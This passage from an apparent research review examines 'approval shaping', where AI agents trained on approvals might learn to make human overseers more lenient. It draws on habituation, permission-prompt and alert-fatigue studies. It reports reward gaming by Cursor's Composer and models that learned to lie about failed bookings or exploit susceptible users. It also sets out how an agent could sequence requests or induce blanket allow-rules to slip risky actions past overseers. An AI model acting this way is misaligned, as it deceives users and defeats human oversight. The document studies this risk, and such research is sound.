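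The control is useful, but it shows only that the agent needed a partner who could change. Stefanos Nikolaidis, who worked on the table-clearing robot in Chen and colleagues' study, told Science News that he would have liked better documentation of how the method changed people's behavior.

The recordings matter most for approval shaping. Companies could have logs of permission prompts in which no agent ever tried to influence anyone. In some sessions, a run of small requests might have led a developer to click faster, and in others, a developer who was clicking fast might have approved a risky command. An algorithm that passes value backward through such logs could learn to make small requests first and the risky one afterward, much as Hong and colleagues' agent learned to combine putting a plate down with picking one up. Nobody has shown this with permission prompts, which are far more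 complex to search than a two-dimensional kitchen with six possible moves.

### Influence that helps people

The researchers mostly see steering as potentially useful. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of a seminar organizer who knows which guest lecturers are most interesting and wants to schedule them so that students keep attending. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents could act as coaches for people who lack information. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that a similar method could learn from fitness apps how to help people keep their exercise resolutions.

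Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that agents should deliberately model and shape people's trust. An agent that noticed a user losing confidence could slow down and make its actions easier to follow. They argue that agents influence people in any case, and that developers can limit this influence, for example by capping how fast trust may change, only if the system represents it explicitly. They acknowledge that an agent able to shape someone's state of mind for good purposes can also do so for bad ones.

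The case for helpful influence is quite strong for permission prompts. A network that can predict when people miss a rare signal could be used to show the riskiest requests when the overseer is most alert. The adversary in the no-go task would need little more than the opposite reward to do this. An agent could also slow the overseer down before an important decision. However, Tsoi and colleagues want to reward agents partly for the person's satisfaction, and Carroll and colleagues' analysis shows why that is dangerous. If the agent can change what satisfies someone, this may be easier than doing better work.

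People may also object to the method even if they like the goal. Micah Carroll told Science News that blocking another cook's path could count as coercion, and that someone might accept an AI system arguing for a strategy but not forcing it on them. An overseer could welcome an explanation of why a command is safe but still resent an agent that arranges its requests to discourage the overseer from reading them.

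Such resentment could limit how much an agent gains. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three versions of a robot that repeatedly had to merge into traffic with a person. People gave a median trust rating of 5 to a version designed to keep their trust, but they increasingly took advantage of its willingness to yield. A version that focused on influencing them received a 2. A third version, which adapted its behavior to each person, influenced people about as effectively as the second but received a 3. An agent that could learn when to stop influencing its overseer might therefore keep the overseer's approval for longer.

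### How far these tasks are from approving a request

Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments received 40 cents, plus a cent for each smiley face or unit of money. Choosing the less profitable square lost them a cent at most, so they had little reason to think hard about it. A developer who approves the wrong command can lose days of work. That should make people more careful, although Claude Code users still approve the great majority of prompts.

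Participants also had no information except past outcomes. The two squares differed only in position and gave rewards equally often, so raising one square's share of a person's choices from 50% to 70% didn't require overcoming any reason to choose the other. An overseer who gets a permission prompt can at least see the command. The results therefore apply best to requests that an overseer cannot easily judge, such as running a long script, and much less to a request that would clearly delete a database.

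The adversary had more control than a coding agent has. It decided whether each choice would be rewarded, whereas an agent usually can't decide whether an approved command will succeed. It could also practice on the same simulated person as often as training required. A company that trains on live reactions can't replay a moment in a session, though it may have very many sessions.

The adversary in the two-square task also had fewer ways to earn its reward than an agent trained on approvals would have. It received a point each time the person chose the target square, and it had no way to make that square better, so it could only learn to influence the person. An agent rewarded for approvals has nearly the same incentive to steer, but it can also write better code, ask for less dangerous permissions or explain its requests more clearly. These may all raise approval more easily than manipulating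 the order of requests.

The sessions were also short. Dezfouli and colleagues measured people's choices only while the adversary was running, over 100 picks, 350 signals or ten rounds of a game. The cooking agent changed its partners' behavior within games of 400 steps. None of these tests checked people again the next day, so they do not show whether a preference built up in one session would last until an overseer's next session.

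## What AI systems trained on users' reactions have learned

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their adversary for steering people. A company that trains on its users' reactions is instead trying to make its product more useful, and it rewards acceptances as a sign of usefulness. Training can still produce a system that gains acceptances in ways the company never intended. The evidence so far comes from two products made by Cursor and from experiments with simulated users.

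### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection would set the threshold at t.

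The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new model would make in the same situations. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49, and the total reward would rise from 5 to 10.6, without any user becoming more willing to accept a suggestion.

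Tab's higher acceptance rate is therefore what would be expected if the model had learned when not to make a suggestion. The simple version of the reward also gives Tab no incentive to influence its users, because it credits each suggestion only for its own acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and includes further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may reflect slightly later effects.

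An older filter in GitHub Copilot bears more directly on whether users' approval depends on their earlier responses. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot scored each possible suggestion using 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. GitHub's engineers presumably found that one response helped to predict the next. Accepting a suggestion may make people more willing to accept another, but it could also be that some stretches of code are easier to complete than others.

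### Composer's questions

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, found two ways around its reward, one of which used invalid tool calls, meaning malformed instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

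Composer's other workaround, described earlier, was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed.

This is good evidence that training on people's responses can change when and how often an agent consults its user, but it doesn't show that the questions changed anyone. Composer avoided a penalty by asking instead of editing, so the questions would have raised its reward just as much with a scripted user who answered every question in the same way. To count as approval shaping, the questions would have to make the user more willing to accept a later edit.

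A different reward can teach the opposite habit. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, describes work in which Sun and colleagues rewrote precise instructions as vague ones and trained an agent with simulated users. They rewarded the agent for productivity, initiative and fit with the user's preferences, and it learned to ask questions only when it needed to.

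Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get something done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. Each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. The argument is convincing for an agent that leaves its user with unfinished work, but weaker for approval shaping, since a user who has become more lenient has less to complain about. In Cursor's tests of an updated Composer 1.5, for instance, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Better code would produce both changes, but users becoming less demanding could too.

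### Whether frequent updates lengthen the credit horizon

Cursor takes five hours to update Composer. It collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks it for regressions. Tab's update cycle takes one and a half to two hours. A developer may therefore work with several versions in a day, and one version could receive approvals that an earlier version had made more likely. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens, so the rest of this argument is inference.

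The updates alone probably do not reinforce the earlier version's behavior. Training on the afternoon's data strengthens what the agent did in the afternoon. If everyone uses the same version, a general rise in leniency makes all its actions look better without favoring any of them. A five-hour cycle also allows about 33 versions a week, so many versions would contribute to a habit that took a week to form.

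Comparing versions on separate groups of users, the outer loop of selection discussed earlier, is more likely to lengthen the horizon, though much would depend on how the company assigns users to versions. If each developer stays with one version for a two-week test, a version that makes its users lenient in the first week benefits in the second. If the software chooses a version separately for each session, most of that benefit goes to the other versions.

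A correlation in the data could have a similar effect. Some projects may call for many small requests every day, and the developers on those projects may become lenient. Small requests would then be correlated with easy approvals in the logs, and training might make such requests more common even though no update accounted for their effect on later approvals.

Training methods differ in how much of what follows a response counts toward its reward. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trains a model on records of a task, the assistant's response and the user's next message, so a response gets credit only for the reaction that immediately follows it. Developers can instead compute one reward for an entire run, but according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, assigning credit becomes harder as runs reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. An early request might well have made a late approval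 more likely, but training may not detect this effect among the run's many other actions.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Cursor's examples are short reports from a company about its own product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled experiments on the same kind of training, with language models playing the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and trained it in four settings.

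| Setting | The simulated user | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | Hints at an opinion and asks for the model's | 1 | To agree, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking software fails | 2 | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
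| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks |

In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations per environment. The researchers added up the simulated user's ratings over each conversation, then updated the model using the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. This method, a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), relies on the model happening to produce a reply that earns a high rating and does not search for clever strategies. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

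The model in the booking setting sometimes behaved much like Composer. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted that the booking software had failed, and it learned, among other things, to carry on as if nothing had happened and ask for more information.

Action advice is the closest of the four to approval shaping, because what the model says first affects how the user rates it later. A user might ask whether it is safe to skip a dose of medication. If the model plays down the danger, the user is more likely to skip the dose, and a user who skips it has a good experience and gives higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. Because the researchers added up the ratings, those later ratings also counted as reward for the advice. The model thus learned to influence a person to get better ratings a step later.

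However, this user was simulated, and the researchers had arranged for the harmful choice to turn out pleasantly. The advice also changed the user's mood and circumstances, whereas approval shaping would change how readily they approve the next request. Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call their finding "feedback gaming" because they think the older term, "feedback tampering", fits deeper and more lasting changes to the user.

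They also tried training over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps. They conclude that their method was not a good enough optimizer, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve. Lengthening the credit horizon therefore does not guarantee that training will find the behavior that the longer horizon rewards.

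### Picking out the susceptible users

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to treat the gameable users differently from everyone else.

The model could respond differently to different users because the prompt contained notes about each one. In one pair of test cases, a man named Mateo reports shouting at his staff and his wife. The model suggested that he explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance when they described him as gullible.

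The model did not need explicit notes to tell users apart. In follow-up experiments in which half of the users were gameable, it could also use slight differences in the first message or wait for a second exchange, although this was sometimes harder. A coding agent usually has much more information about its user. After twenty permission prompts, the session may show which requests the developer refuses and which they readily approve. Training on approvals could therefore favor different sequences for different overseers, and this would not be visible in the average approval rate.

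In these experiments, adding standard safety examples reduced the harmful behavior very little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but no version of the filter was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of making them instead.

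Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to identify the harmful models. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the model behave better toward its users. A filter or test that judges one message at a time would be even less likely to catch approval shaping, because the early requests can be entirely harmless.

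### Larger models were safer in one setting and worse in two

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested how much these results depend on the model and the setting. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings: therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half of the simulated users were gameable. A separate model scored how harmful each reply was, and the researchers compared the scores for gameable and other users.

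In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in harm. In action advice and political questions, larger models exploited these users more (+0.81 and +0.72). The contrast between therapy talk and action advice is odd, because both involve a person considering something harmful.

The researchers looked for the cause by changing action advice one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in therapy talk only when they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a reassurance-seeking tone.

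Safety training explains the protection that did appear. Two models with about 7 billion parameters but no safety training became as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that compares five replies to the same prompt, so it can strengthen only what a model already says fairly often. Safety-trained models rarely encourage a drug habit, so the method has little of that behavior to strengthen.

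That protection probably wouldn't extend to approval shaping. Nothing in ordinary safety training discourages an agent from making three harmless requests before a risky one, and an agent working on a real project will produce such sequences by chance. It is harder for training to reinforce the order of the requests, and this experiment did not test whether that happens because it rewarded individual replies.

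A model's behavior before training also poorly predicted how much it would exploit users afterward. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap between the two groups of users, but after training, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited gameable users more than models a fraction of its size did. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question earned higher rewards, apart from any effect of how harmful the reply was. Simulated users may therefore encourage an agent to ask more questions, whether or not real users would welcome them.

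### Training over whole conversations

These experiments used conversations of one or two replies, but agents now also train over much longer ones. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a language model to play the user, fixed its parameters and trained an agent in conversations with it of up to 16 turns. The agent's actions got credit for later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.8 per turn.

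A horizon of that length is long enough for shaping to increase the agent's return in the worked example, where small requests strengthen the overseer's habit of approving large ones. Over 16 slots with a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that sends only large requests has an expected discounted return of 0.97. Opening with two small requests raises it to 1.38, but a third would lower it. If an overseer changed as quickly as the one in the example, a training method already in use could give early small requests enough credit to favor shaping.

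The researchers built MIMESIS because ordinary chatbots are unrealistic when they play users. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading chatbots played the customer. MIMESIS was trained on 21.2 million examples of what people said next in real conversations, and on 2,155 conversations in which people also reported what they were thinking. Agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulated users that neither had encountered in training.

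In PersuadeGym, one of the training tasks, the simulated user has an opinion that can change. After each argument from the agent, the user reports a position on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and the agent earns reward for moving it. The agent is therefore trained to change a simulated person's mind over several turns, but this change is the goal of the task, not a way to win approval for something else.

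The agent's learned strategy did not work on every simulated user. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user, which left eight others. The agent trained with the full method was more persuasive than the untrained one with five of them and less persuasive with three. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, training lowered the agent's score from 32.94 to 13.89. As in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, a strategy for influencing one learner could be ineffective or counterproductive with another.

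### What a simulated overseer would need

An agent could learn approval shaping from a simulation only if the simulated user's answers depended on earlier requests. They can depend on them even when the simulator's parameters are fixed, because the simulator reads the conversation before each reply. It can therefore refuse a request at turn 2 and accept the same request at turn 12. But if it starts every conversation afresh, the agent can learn to exploit only changes within a single conversation.

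The simulator would also have to change the way people do. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS to reproduce 13 kinds of behavior, such as adding requirements after work has begun, refusing to answer a clarifying question and pressing impatiently for results. The list unsurprisingly doesn't include a growing readiness to say yes, because the researchers were looking for ways in which users are difficult. MIMESIS may have learned some of that tendency from its millions of examples anyway.

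A simulated user might also keep saying yes for reasons unrelated to human habits. Language models often continue a pattern in the text they have just read, so one that has said yes ten times might say yes again. An agent in training would exploit this tendency as readily as it would exploit a human habit.

The simulated developer also has to experience the consequences of what they approve. One who never discovers a deleted file has no reason to become stricter, so shaping would be easier in the simulation than at work. A developer who approves everything from the beginning also makes a poor test, because the agent has nothing to gain by changing them. Finally, the reward has to count approvals or depend on actions that need them. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing a job benefits from a more lenient overseer if refusals hinder its work.

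Phan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their agents on people. They also note that task rewards can favor manipulation, and that they did not measure users' trust, autonomy or long-term welfare.

### Whether a system changes people's later ratings

No study from 2026 appears to have varied an AI system's earlier behavior and then measured how people rated identical later work. The closest studies measure either immediate ratings or other changes over time.

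In immediate ratings, people favor flattery, at least over bluntness. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated replies from a sycophantic system 9% higher in quality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas, and people rated the objective one 3.66 for respect on average and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary persona did about as well as the sycophantic ones, so more flattery added little. Training on such ratings would reward pleasing replies one at a time, and so reward persuasion within a single exchange.

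Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with a sycophantic system, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their social lives. A system's behavior can evidently change what people want from it, though seeking advice is different from approving a command.

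*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, reports that users settle on two to four ways of phrasing their requests after a few sessions, and that their early interactions are closely associated with whether they keep using the system. Users may have learned these habits from the system, or people who write differently may have different needs.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and for others it knew nothing about them. Repeated exposure affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than whether it adapted to them. Ratings can therefore shift over several days even when a system remembers nothing from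 one day to the next, so a company that saw approvals change over a similar period could not attribute the change to what its agent had learned about users.

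## How reviewers' approvals change in real use

Participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues came to see a chatbot differently within five days. Records of people at work cover much longer periods and are the most direct evidence on the first condition for approval shaping, that the same request is more or less likely to be approved depending on what came before it. Some of these records involve software that follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from the answers it gets, so they also show how much approval can drift when no agent is optimizing for it.

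### Seven months of code review

Coding agents often submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers could approve the changes, ask for revisions or just comment. The researchers sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had at the time and divided them into tenths.

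| | First tenth of experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Within each reviewer's own history, the rise in approval was smaller, from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

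Between January and June 2025, the share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.7% to about 39% for agents' pull requests, but fell from 37.8% to 29.1% for human-written ones in the same projects. This counts against reviewers having become more lenient in general, but the agents' code may have improved. The human work may also have changed. If developers gave the easy jobs to agents, the pull requests they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

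People who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Approval of Cursor fell, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed rather than the agents. However, all four agents received updates during 2025, and if they had all improved, the result would look much the same.

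The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. They fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers, and approval rose with experience for 65% of them but with the date for only 46%. This fits a change in the reviewers better than steady improvement in the agents. But reviewers gain experience only as time passes, and half of the 400 reviewers had no more than 17 reviews, so there was little data to separate the two effects.

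### Why the reviewers approved more

The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers learned from experience that agents' code deserved approval, they were working through a growing backlog, or they stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews.

The evidence for a backlog is mixed. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the second, which suggests longer queues. But this delay had almost no correlation with approval (0.08). It also doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading, because it includes time they spent on other things.

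The researchers favor habituation, mainly because inline comments fell by 22% and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that a reviewer who had simply come to trust the code would approve more often but inspect it just as thoroughly.

The drop in inline comments per review is weaker evidence of less careful reading than it looks, because people comment mostly when they object to something. Suppose that approving reviews never contained comments and that the other reviews always contained the same average number. Non-approving reviews fell from 72.1% of the total to 57.6%, so comments per review would have dropped from 1.01 to 0.81 with no change in how carefully anyone read, close to the actual figure of 0.79. Real approvals sometimes include comments, so the shift toward approval probably explains less of the drop than this. Even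 so, a reviewer who reads good code carefully may leave no comment.

The study acknowledges that it did not measure the code's quality. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but a 50-line change can be excellent or terrible. Developers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would improve the pull requests without any change in the agent or the reviewer. Agents may therefore have earned reviewers' trust, and the study cannot show that the same pull request would have been more likely to be approved later.

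### Dangerous commands late in a session

Anthropic's test with paid testers comes closer to holding the request constant. The 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was always a mistake, so better work by the agent could not justify approving it more often. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, and less often after 50 or more prompts than early in a session.

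However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one. If the researchers did not randomly choose when the command appeared, some of the decline could be due to which testers were still taking part that late. The testers also had none of their own files at risk.

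If the whole decline was learning, it gives a rough value for the learning rate, which was made up in the worked example. A fall from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts means that each prompt removed about 2.4% of the tester's remaining resistance, compared with 20% in the example. At that rate, shaping would hardly be worthwhile for these commands. An agent that opened with a harmless request would give up a slot in which one of these commands had an 83% chance of approval. In return, the chance of approval in each later slot would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, so the agent would need more than 200 slots to come out ahead.

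This is because the testers were so lenient to begin with. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. If that resistance declined equally fast, the gain from an opening harmless request would make up for the slot it used after about 66 slots. The incentive to shape approval should therefore be strongest where overseers still refuse fairly often.

### From approving to not being asked

The approval rate for prompts in Claude Code appears to have risen, from 93% in Anthropic's account of building auto mode to 97% in the figure it gave in August 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, since the number of users was growing quickly and the company does not say how it calculated either one. Developers can also tell the software to stop asking about routine commands, which removes easy approvals from the data.

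In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to let an agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.

An agent rewarded for getting its actions through would gain far more from such a rule than from a slightly more lenient overseer. The rule lasts until somebody removes it, and it works whether the developer is tired, alert or away from the desk. If a run of tedious prompts drove a developer to write one, the agent could benefit for weeks. Anthropic's figures don't show whether prompts were more frequent than usual before a new rule.

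Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

These users may have moved their scrutiny elsewhere, and some evidence suggests their trust was earned. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But users who no longer approve each action have more reason to interrupt, because that is now the only way to stop one. Even if they interrupt twice as often, they could be scrutinizing the agent less than they would if they had to approve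 every command.

The figures also don't follow a fixed group of people. They cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the report appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing from the start to let it work without approving each action. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may have always wanted to give the agent more independence and only later found the setting.

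### What developers say they do

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is higher, since people may not notice or admit such a change. Nearly half of the developers (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default.

The change varies with the type of request. Most developers said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). If their accounts are accurate, a long run of harmless requests would mostly make them careless about other harmless requests, which would be of little use to an agent. But most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were obviously dangerous, which is a reason for doubt.

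Reviewers can also become cautious again. One interviewee, P12, had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. An overseer's standards can therefore change because of other people's experiences, and a log of the overseer's own sessions would not show the cause.

For tools that learn from past decisions, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because an approval given in a hurry looks the same in the data as one given after thought. Any company that trains an agent on approvals faces the same ambiguity.

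*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking about each action, and in 31 the prompt did not include enough information for an informed decision (some reports involved both). One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

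That sequence resembles approval shaping, since permission for a small job made a disaster possible, but there is no sign that the agent had learned to ask for the small job first. The reports also can't be used to estimate how often approvals go wrong, because people don't file them when an agent behaves well. They are more useful for studying what overseers learn from harm. In 83% of the reports that showed whether the user had noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. In the rest, the user noticed it later or not at all. People rarely report harm they haven't found, so the real share of unnoticed harm is probably larger.

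### Consent dialogs

People were clicking through requests long before coding agents existed. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to agree, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite wording would make them more likely to.

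Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that people were used to license agreements, which they have to accept before a program will install. The more the new dialog looked like one, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording may have slightly increased acceptance, but it also made the dialog look less familiar, which had a larger effect. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help to tell thoughtful answers from automatic ones.

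The effect of users' previous experience is an inference here, because the experiment varied only the dialog and not what people had clicked on before. If the inference is right, a habit of accepting formed in one program can carry over to another. An overseer might bring such a habit to the first session with a new agent. The agent could then gain approvals by making a risky request look routine, though that would be persuasion within a single request.

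### Medical alerts

Hospitals and clinics have kept better records of repeated prompts than any that software companies have published. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the software may display a warning or reminder. The doctor can carry on by overriding it, much as a developer carries on by approving a prompt.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. Together they received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the typical clinician accepted 19% of theirs. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen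 for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no difference to acceptance.

Clinicians overrode repeat reminders for the same patient 88% of the time if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. This could be habit, or they may have had a good reason to override the first reminder that still applied to the repeats.

The study found no sign that reminders lost their effect simply with time. Of six new reminders that the researchers could follow for at least six months, only one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been as desensitized as they would get. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, however, doctors' response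 rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

An agent rewarded only for results within the same session would not learn from a decline that slow. It could learn from any effect that the number of prompts in one visit had on a clinician's responses, but Ancker and colleagues compared averages for different clinicians and did not test whether a clinician became less responsive during a visit.

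Ignoring alerts is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports, from a review of medical records, that only 7.3% of medication alerts were clinically appropriate and that 6% led to an inappropriate response. A high override rate can therefore mean that physicians have correctly learned that most alerts don't matter, just as a high approval rate can mean that reviewers have correctly learned that nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless.

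An agent can still exploit such experience. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as doing so has proved worthwhile. If one request in 20 deserved a careful look, an overseer who behaved this way would look carefully at about 5% of requests. An agent that split its harmless work into three times as many requests would reduce the share deserving a careful look to one in 58, or 1.7%. The overseer would then be about a third as likely to examine the risky request, even though that request had not changed.

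Over longer periods the change can be small. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, doctors at two large medical centers overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. When people already dismiss most alerts, the override rate has little room to rise.

Timing also matters. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study appeared at that moment. A coding agent could similarly learn that developers approve more readily when they are busy with something else.

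### The previous decision

In some settings, one approval makes the next less likely, the opposite of what habituation predicts. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined asylum rulings, loan application reviews and baseball umpires' calls. In all three, people were somewhat more likely to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, for reasons unrelated to the merits.

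Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's main explanation is that people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so a judge who has granted asylum several times in a row starts to feel that a refusal is due. They found the effect was stronger after longer streaks, when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had less experience or weaker incentives to be accurate. They could not rule out that each case simply looked better or worse by contrast with the one before.

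Permission prompts come in long streaks of similar requests, close together, so an agent that began with many easy ones might make its overseer suspicious. But the effect was also stronger among moderate decision-makers, who did not decide nearly every case the same way. A developer who approves 97% of prompts has no reason to think a refusal is due. Code reviewers, who approved about a third of the time, are closer to the judges. A run of approvals might make them less likely to approve the next request, even as months of experience made them more likely to, and an agent would have to learn which effect was larger.

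### Tired reviewers

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people out and makes their later decisions worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarizes the best-known evidence. An Israeli parole board granted more requests early in the day, fewer as the session went on, and more again after a lunch break. Doctors prescribed antibiotics more often later in their shifts. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, one of which analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day.

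In these examples, tired people seem to choose whatever is easiest. For the parole board, the easiest choice was to refuse parole, which leaves the prisoner where they are, and for the doctors it was to write a prescription, which satisfies the patient and ends the appointment. A tired overseer at a permission prompt would presumably approve the request.

The evidence for decision fatigue is less secure than the number of studies suggests. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) point out that most of it comes from patterns researchers found in existing records without committing to an analysis beforehand. They also criticize earlier work for not clearly defining decision fatigue. If harder cases tend to come up later in the day, decisions will change even when nobody is tired. Andersson and colleagues looked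 for decision fatigue in detailed records from a national telephone service where healthcare professionals assess how urgently callers need care, and found no evidence of it.

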